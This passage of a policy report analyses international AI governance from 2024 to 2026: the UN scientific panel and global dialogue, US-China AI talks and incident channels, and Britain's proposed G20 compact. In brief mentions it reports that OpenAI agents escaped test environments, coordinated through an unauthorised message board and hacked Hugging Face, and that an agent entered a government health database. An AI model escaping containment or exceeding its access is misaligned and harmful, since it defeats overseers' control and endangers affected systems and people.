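|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

Only the G7 members scored seven, and no other country could have, because one of the texts was the G7's own. The 118 countries that scored zero include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one is in the Eastern European group, and none is in the Western European and Others Group.

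China had backed two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. In 2024, 22 other countries had also backed two, and 139, most of the world's countries, had backed fewer. China was still badly under-represented for a country with such a large AI industry.

The figure of 118 depends on the sample, which left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts. It is also out of date, because 89 countries have since signed the New Delhi Declaration. Only 75 had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least a dozen of the signatories must have previously joined none.

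The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI accepted that small groups made sense while governments were still experimenting, but argued that such groups would later defeat their own aims, such as compatible rules and safety worldwide. For instance, if governments agreed to ban some kinds of AI, the ban would work only if every country accepted it and someone monitored compliance.

The experts made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a technical standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not propose an inspectorate. People they consulted had said that monitoring and enforcement would first need a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution these powers.

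### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on helping countries build the capacity to use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the American text had more than 120 co-sponsors and the Chinese text more than 140.

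Neither resolution created legal duties, so co-sponsoring committed states to little. But Washington evidently saw the General Assembly as a useful place to lead. That December it convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where a British diplomat praised US leadership in the field and mentioned the March resolution (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

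On 22 September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they decided to create the scientific panel and start the dialogue, the first two items on the experts' list. They took another eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted these on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

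Both bodies have limited mandates. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can inform governments but not tell them what to do. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, although the experts had wanted two meetings a year, and it ends with a summary by the chairs. Neither body may deal with military AI. The UN Secretariat must support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

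### How the panel is chosen, and the vote on it

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly laid down the following procedure:

1. The secretary-general publishes an open call with criteria. Governments may nominate people.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.
3. The secretary-general recommends 40 names, weighing expertise and the balance of regions, sexes and levels of development. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.
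4. The General Assembly appoints them.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the scientific panel on AI. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans among the nominees, the maximum for any country, as well as experts from Russia, Iran and Israel.

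The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on one and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian expert, who it said was managing a leading state-owned bank (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

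The American vote is puzzling because the United States had let the terms pass without a vote six months earlier, in August 2025. It could easily have forced one then. That same morning it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Trump administration was in office on both occasions, so a change of president can't explain the difference.

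| Decision | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Consensus | Led it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Consensus | Co-sponsored it | Led it |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Consensus | Did not ask for a vote | Supported it |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against | In favour |

### What the panel has published

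The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The report covers seven areas, from the state of the science to jobs, human rights and child safety. The panel's main concern is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio added that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations (2026)).

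According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

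The panel has also begun to publish shorter briefs. One, published as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, describes how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel was therefore able to analyse a serious incident at an American company within about two months, without needing the US government's backing. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

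Much of this overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. The panel covers more subjects, but its main advantage is political, since a government outside the Western groups has less reason to dismiss findings from experts it helped to appoint. Governments' involvement could also be a weakness. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body has to satisfy governments without letting them influence the science, and that it will lose authority if it fails at either. When Britain voted for the panel, it asked members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and then publish those procedures.

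### The first dialogue, in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 UN members as attending, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Even the lower figures far exceed those for any AI summit except Paris and New Delhi. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

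The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. This weakens the case for expecting a universal forum to produce strong safety rules, since governments would have to agree to them.

The session's only formal product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

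- AI holds great promise but has wide social and economic effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them takes sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

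This is the chairs' account of the discussion, so no government is committed to it. The chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what a negotiation would have to settle.

The third point looks especially generous. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reviews the delegations' statements. It finds no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by the Group of 77 and China (the bloc of developing countries with which China speaks at the UN) or by the group of friends that China and Zambia convened. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law.

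However, the split does not closely follow the coalitions. Japan, a G7 member and a founder of the Global Partnership, also left out human rights, and Uruguay, which included them, had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February. A short speech is also weak evidence of what a government would accept in a text. China and the rest of the bloc had agreed to resolution 79/325, which makes respect for human rights one of the dialogue's subjects.

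EJIL: Talk! described access to technology as the theme most likely to lead to real commitments. That seems right, because developing countries want access and China has offered it. But the dialogue has no fund to pay for it.

### The American position

The Trump administration has rejected UN governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and "global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN launched the dialogue in New York the next day.

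Kratsios explained his position more fully in New Delhi five months later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local", and that bureaucracies and centralised control would stop countries adopting the technology. At the vote on the panel, the American delegate called it and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

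The delegate feared that these bodies would "regulate or stifle", but a panel that may not prescribe and a two-day meeting that adopts no rules can hardly do either. Washington's real concern is probably what they might lead to. In September 2026 Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That fear is more reasonable, since non-binding texts sometimes become binding.

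The American interest is clear, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. It could expect to be outvoted on access to technology, and perhaps on its chip controls. The delegate described AI as a technology that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Through Pax Silica and its export programme, by contrast, the United States can offer what other countries want and set terms in return.

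### The Chinese position

Chinese officials regularly call the UN the main channel for governing AI. China voted for the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In the Security Council debate of September 2026, China's ambassador took the opposite side from Kratsios.

The UN track suits China in several ways. No host can exclude it from talks at the UN. It can usually count on sympathy from the Group of 77, most of whose members also want cheaper technology and more say over it. Capacity-building can win customers for Chinese companies. Beijing also faces less pressure over surveillance and censorship in the UN than in a group that selects its members by their respect for human rights.

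China's support for the UN has not yet required it to do anything difficult, such as opening a laboratory to inspectors or delaying a model. China has also founded WAICO outside the UN, although WAICO's treaty includes a promise to support the UN's work. So China's votes show that it prefers the UN as a venue, but not that it would accept strong rules made there.

Both sides appeal to sovereignty, but for different purposes. The United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty", meaning that global bodies should not interfere with governments (United States). When the Assembly adopted the panel's terms, the Group of 77 and China had invoked sovereignty to demand that developing countries be fully included in making the rules.

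### Military AI and the Security Council

Because the panel and the dialogue cover only civilian AI, governments deal with military uses elsewhere in the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. More than 150 states voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views.

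In November 2025 the disarmament committee voted on a separate text about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. More than 150 states again voted in favour. The United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained. In the same session the American delegation called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". China's abstention resembles its conduct at the later summits on military AI.

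The Security Council is the only UN body that can make decisions binding on every member. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea followed in September 2025 and France in September 2026. All four belong to the testing agreement that left China out at Bletchley Park, so members of the smaller groups have also taken AI to the UN. In the 2025 debate, France cited the Global Partnership as a way of putting AI to good use, according to the United Nations.

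The French meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable models, including the possibility that people lose control of them. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution on AI yet, and either the United States or China could veto one.

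### Slow and non-binding, but open to all

The UN has been slow, mostly because governments took so long to set up its scientific panel. They decided to create the panel in September 2024, then spent eleven months negotiating its terms and nearly six more choosing its members. Its first report came out 21 months after the decision. The International AI Safety Report took about 15 months from the Bletchley summit to its first full edition, and there was less to negotiate because a single host government organised it.

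If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, it would have grown at least eightfold over those 21 months. A UN treaty would probably take years longer, and governments would then have to ratify it.

The complaint that UN texts on AI aren't binding applies almost as well to the alternatives. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found 29 documents from UN bodies that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. Most texts from the smaller groups aren't binding either, and the Council of Europe's treaty is not yet in force. The UN system at least has older treaties to draw on. The advisory body listed 23 binding instruments in particular fields that may also apply to AI.

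Supporters of the UN reply that its open membership makes it more legitimate than any group with selected members. The experts conceded that the UN was "far from perfect", but thought its inclusiveness and basis in international law offered the best hope of governing AI fairly. A farmer in Malawi may lose a loan because of an algorithm whose standards were set in Paris or Shanghai, and the UN is the only forum where Malawi's government had a right to discuss those standards from the start.

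This is a strong argument about who should have a say, but a weaker one about results, because computing power is so unevenly spread. By the panel's figures, the United States and China have roughly 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A rule on frontier AI accepted by the other 191 members but not by these two would miss most of the activity it was meant to govern. Axios (2025) concluded from the American position that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on how to respond to a future AI disaster.

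Universal membership is more useful where many countries have to do the same thing, such as reporting incidents in a common format or recognising one another's tests. It also helps establish facts that rivals can both cite. At a Brookings forum in July 2026, one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing groups, like an orchestra's conductor, without writing a new framework. Those groups would have to accept the UN's coordination, and the United States leads several of them.

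The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to write a summary and also hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If Washington refuses to take part, the co-chairs could produce a text without it, or one worded so generally that Washington has no reason to object.

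The Assembly has not scheduled a dialogue after that one. At its review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027, it can decide whether to continue the dialogue and the panel. The February 2026 vote suggests that a majority would keep both, whatever the United States does.

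## Direct US-China talks and the British plan for a G20 agreement

In 2026 the United States opposed the UN's new AI bodies but opened direct talks on AI with China. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year, and their governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Britain hopes to bring both countries into a broader agreement through the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

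### Two steps under Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

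Biden and Xi themselves got a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side probably gave up little, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch missiles, and each would find it almost impossible to check the other's command systems. But they specified which decision people must control, which makes the understanding clearer than most of what the two governments have agreed since.

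### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement confirmed earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. It included no date or agenda.

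Chinese analysts were fairly hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. There was good reason for caution, because the Geneva talks had also begun with an agreement between the two countries' leaders.

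In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They were to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first round took place in New York that September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it as part of wider trade consultations led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. It was the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump, though China's commerce ministry called it their first ever, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents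 that affect national security.

Trade negotiators ran these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the ones in Geneva. This connects the dialogue to people close to both presidents, but also means a tariff dispute could easily interrupt it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's official account, in which Xi proposes that the two sides continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump agrees that they should "strengthen cooperation". Hours earlier, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The two positions are compatible if cooperation means exchanging information without adding rules, which is roughly what the governments then agreed.

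Each government published its own text. The American one appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the two texts as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
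| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The texts match on everything important but differ over the name, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". This minor discrepancy is a reason to be careful when only one government reports an agreement.

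CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought working groups on such issues could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel would need

The channel could be useful in a crisis. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a network in the other, the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. The escape of OpenAI's agents that July had made such an incident a realistic concern.

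However, neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

People involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November. This comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested three subjects for that round:

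- which risks count as major, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one;
- how to place the talks within a broader exchange in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

The second subject is the most ambitious, since neither government has publicly accepted a duty to report, let alone a penalty for failing to do so. The commentary's link to state media suggests that Beijing was at least comfortable with these ideas, although they are not an official agenda.

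Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States wanted the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another report of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

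The American and Chinese ideas would fit together fairly well, because officials can't usefully compare tests until they agree on which dangers to test for, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted to begin by settling that. Sharing testing methods would also bring China into work that the network of testing institutes has so far done without it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and reports of the meeting seem to contradict one another. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on safety measures. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported contrasting approaches. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

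Both reports are based on Trump's remarks that day. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He then said in a speech that he would not allow strong regulation that would control or suppress AI.

A person can hold both views, because an incident channel or a promise about weapons can be a guardrail in a loose sense without imposing rules on AI companies. But "agreed" is too strong a word for an opinion that two leaders shared without deciding what it covered, and there appears to be no joint text. The remark does not show that Washington had softened its opposition to binding rules for developers.

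Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation.

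Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. According to a headline on the meeting in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm the part about military AI.

If Beijing confirms it, the understanding would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to other uses of force. It would also be a surprising change, because nine months earlier both governments had declined to sign the A Coruña principles, which affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Perhaps each finds such a promise easier to make to its main rival than to a large group of states. A promise is also easier to make in conversation than in a published document that others can cite.

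The two countries are still competing while they cooperate. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding, and he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Did the November round take place?

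Neither government appears to have announced a second round of the dialogue by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) also referred to a dialogue scheduled for November.

Officials may have treated the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and neither September text specified who had to attend the next exchange. News accounts of the summit describe what the leaders and Bessent said but don't mention a separate session on AI.

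The September round became public within days, so the silence since then makes it more likely that no formal November round took place, although the two sides could have met privately. Either way, there are still no published rules for the incident channel.

Abiri approved of the channel but noted that governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. He wanted the two countries' next talks to cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods is a small step in that direction, though companies would not have to use them.

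### The G20 ministers' statement

The United States and China can also negotiate through the G20, since both are members. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and adopted a joint statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains among its subjects.

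The ministers' main concern was growth. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that they had overcome political differences to endorse policies that would speed up innovation and investment. They also warned against overly strict rules for new technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's Thai-language report *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI*. The statement stresses national sovereignty as well, which fits the US position at the UN.

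China sent a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that he supported open-source AI, a "non-discriminatory" system of standards, and the UN as the main channel for writing them. These positions were compatible with accepting a text in favour of innovation. Washington objects to regulation and Beijing to export controls, so a general warning about excessive rules was probably easy for both to support.

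South Africa presumably had no part in the statement, since Washington was not inviting it to G20 meetings that year.

The Chapel Hill agreement showed that the G20 can still produce an AI text that both the United States and China accept. It is weaker evidence that they would accept one about safety, because it called for governments to do more of what they already wanted to do.

### The Manchester Compact

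Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, wants the G20 to address AI safety. He first proposed a worldwide AI deal on the eve of the UN General Assembly in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he argued Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise in its AI Security Institute. Burnham did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

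By 30 November Burnham was more alarmed. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a prospect he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

He wants Britain's G20 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

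1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is built for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and kept away from people who would misuse it.

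These are aims, and Britain has not yet published a draft agreement. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The announcement does not cover who would choose the independent experts, how much access they would have to models, or what would happen if a developer refused them access.

The third guardrail matters most for enforcement because, without outside checks, governments would have to rely on developers to report their own compliance with the other three.

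### Would the United States and China accept it?

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that the compact needs both the United States and China. That is hard to dispute, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. If China stayed out, American companies and officials could argue that the compact was helping their main competitor.

Neither government appears to have publicly committed itself to the compact, but their earlier statements give some idea of how each would respond.

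Both governments should find the first guardrail fairly easy to accept. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, and Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgement in command. The two governments have also accepted part of the second by agreeing to an incident channel. But Burnham also wants the public to be informed, and the bilateral channel would let the two governments keep warnings to themselves.

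Independent checks would be much harder to agree on. Washington is willing to exchange testing methods, but it can do that without letting anyone inspect a model. Letting a foreign expert examine one before release would be a large concession for either country, because the expert might learn commercial or military secrets.

China might also object to who is writing the standards. Jiang wanted the UN to lead that work, while Burnham has assigned it to a British institute that coordinates a testing network without Chinese members. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries but didn't specify in the announcement whether that includes China. Involving Chinese experts in the drafting would give Beijing less reason to treat the standards as a Western project.

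The two governments could disagree about who counts as "bad actors" under the fourth guardrail. Bessent has complained about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks, and Chinese officials often describe American controls as the misuse of technology for political ends.

The greater obstacle is probably American politics. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. A short, voluntary compact that creates no new institution might avoid that objection, as the New Delhi Declaration did, but it would be unlikely to provide strong checks on developers.

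### The two routes compared

| | US-China talks | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The two leading AI powers only | All G20 members, if the host invites them |
| Content so far | A dialogue, an incident channel, and reported understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions | A ministers' statement in favour of innovation, and a British proposal on safety |
| Verification | None announced | Independent checks on developers, if members accept the compact |
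| Dependence on leaders | Very high, since Trump and Xi made the main decisions themselves | High, since any member can withhold consent and the presidency changes every year |

Direct talks are better suited to an emergency. Two governments can exchange a warning in minutes, and they may share details that they would never give to twenty others. But direct talks leave out every other country. If an American or Chinese model attacked a hospital in Brazil, nothing published so far would oblige either government to tell Brazil.

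Through the EU and the African Union, the G20 gives roughly half of the UN's members at least indirect representation, far more than direct US-China talks would. But a single reluctant government can weaken a G20 text, and at present the United States and China could both be reluctant to accept outside checks.

Roytburg's account of the UN Security Council meeting in September includes a third approach, which could use either route. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, the easiest of the three steps because neither side has to let the other inspect anything.

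Both routes are also fragile. The talks that began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue under the next American president, and formal dialogue did not resume for more than two years. Britain will lead the G20 for only one year, and Burnham has to reach a deal with an American president who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Even if he succeeds, later G20 presidencies could drop the subject, though other governments could still cite a published text.

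Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year during the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They could set a new date for the dialogue there, and Burnham could find out whether either of them is willing to negotiate on the British standards.

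## Does leaving China out make a shared global regime less likely?

By late 2026 the United States and China were negotiating over AI directly, while each also led groups that did not include the other. In international relations, a "regime" is the set of rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject. A shared regime for AI would require both countries to accept the same core rules, though not necessarily within one organisation.

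Excluding China from the Global Partnership and similar groups could make a shared global regime less likely, because rules written without China may not apply to Chinese developers and may give China a reason to write its own. But rivalry between the United States and China could explain both the exclusion and the lack of common rules. If so, admitting China would change little.

### Regime complexes and forum shopping

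Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, in a 2004 paper on plant genetic resources. These are the seeds and other plant material that breeders and drug companies use. Governments had long treated this material as a common heritage that anyone could collect. Later, companies in rich countries wanted patents on the plants they improved, and poorer countries wanted control over the wild plants on their territory. The UN's food agency, a treaty on biodiversity and the World Trade Organization (WTO) all came to have rules on the subject, and none had authority over the others.

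They expected negotiations in a regime complex to have four features:

- Negotiators rarely start afresh, because rules that already exist elsewhere limit what they can agree.
- Governments go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give them the result they want.
- Rules made in different places conflict, sometimes because a government created the conflict on purpose to force a change.
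- Governments settle many of these conflicts while putting the rules into practice, and not in a new treaty.

AI governance fits the description of a regime complex fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a regime complex was more likely than "a single, tidy, institutional solution". *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the present institutions as new and partly overlapping.

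The United States and China have each sought out forums that favor their positions. The United States disliked the Paris summit's statement, then wrote its own text on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed at a Pax Silica meeting. China took capacity-building to the UN General Assembly, where it could count on the votes of developing countries.

A government shut out of existing forums has fewer forums to choose from, which gives it a reason to create another. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this "competitive regime creation" in 2014. Guey, Bougault and colleagues apply the term to China's new organisation in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), though they think it will probably work more as a caucus for developing countries than as a rival rule-maker.

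In a 2011 paper on climate change, Keohane and Victor argued that a regime complex, or loose set of institutions, can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty when governments' interests differ and the science is changing. So having several AI forums doesn't show that a shared regime has failed. It matters more whether the forums' rules are compatible and cover the developers who need to be covered.

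*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the theory suits ordinary commercial AI, where institutions deal with the same problem from different angles, but not the contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of work. It describes that contest as one between opposed security systems with incompatible goals. "Incompatible" seems too strong, since neither government gains if a model escapes its developer's control. But the distinction between commercial AI and AGI helps explain why the two countries can agree on text about skills and growth much more easily than on limits to their best models.

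### The case for starting with a coalition

In 1998, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that international agreements in general should start with a small group. When every government joins at the start, the least willing ones weaken the agreement. If the most willing governments begin alone and admit others only as their preferences move closer to the group's, the group can end up with deeper commitments even after it has grown.

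Brookings applied similar reasoning to the meetings that began at Bletchley Park, though it did not want China excluded. It argued in 2024 that AI changes too quickly for a slow, formal process like the UN's climate panel. It said a network of testing institutes could revise its methods as models improved, and other countries could then adopt methods that already worked.

Supporters of coalitions expect them to reach agreement faster, make deeper commitments and admit more countries later. The record offers only limited support for the claim about speed. Britain quickly secured the Bletchley Declaration with China taking part, while the Council of Europe's treaty, negotiated without China, is still not in force. Whether the text is a declaration or a treaty seems to affect speed more than whether China takes part.

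The record on depth is better but mixed. The testing network ran joint exercises, which no group that includes China has done. Brookings compared the G7's code of conduct with the commitments companies made at Seoul, which a Chinese developer signed. The G7 code was more specific about adversarial testing, labelling AI-generated content and public reports, but only the Seoul commitments required companies to define a level of risk they would not accept, which is arguably the more demanding promise.

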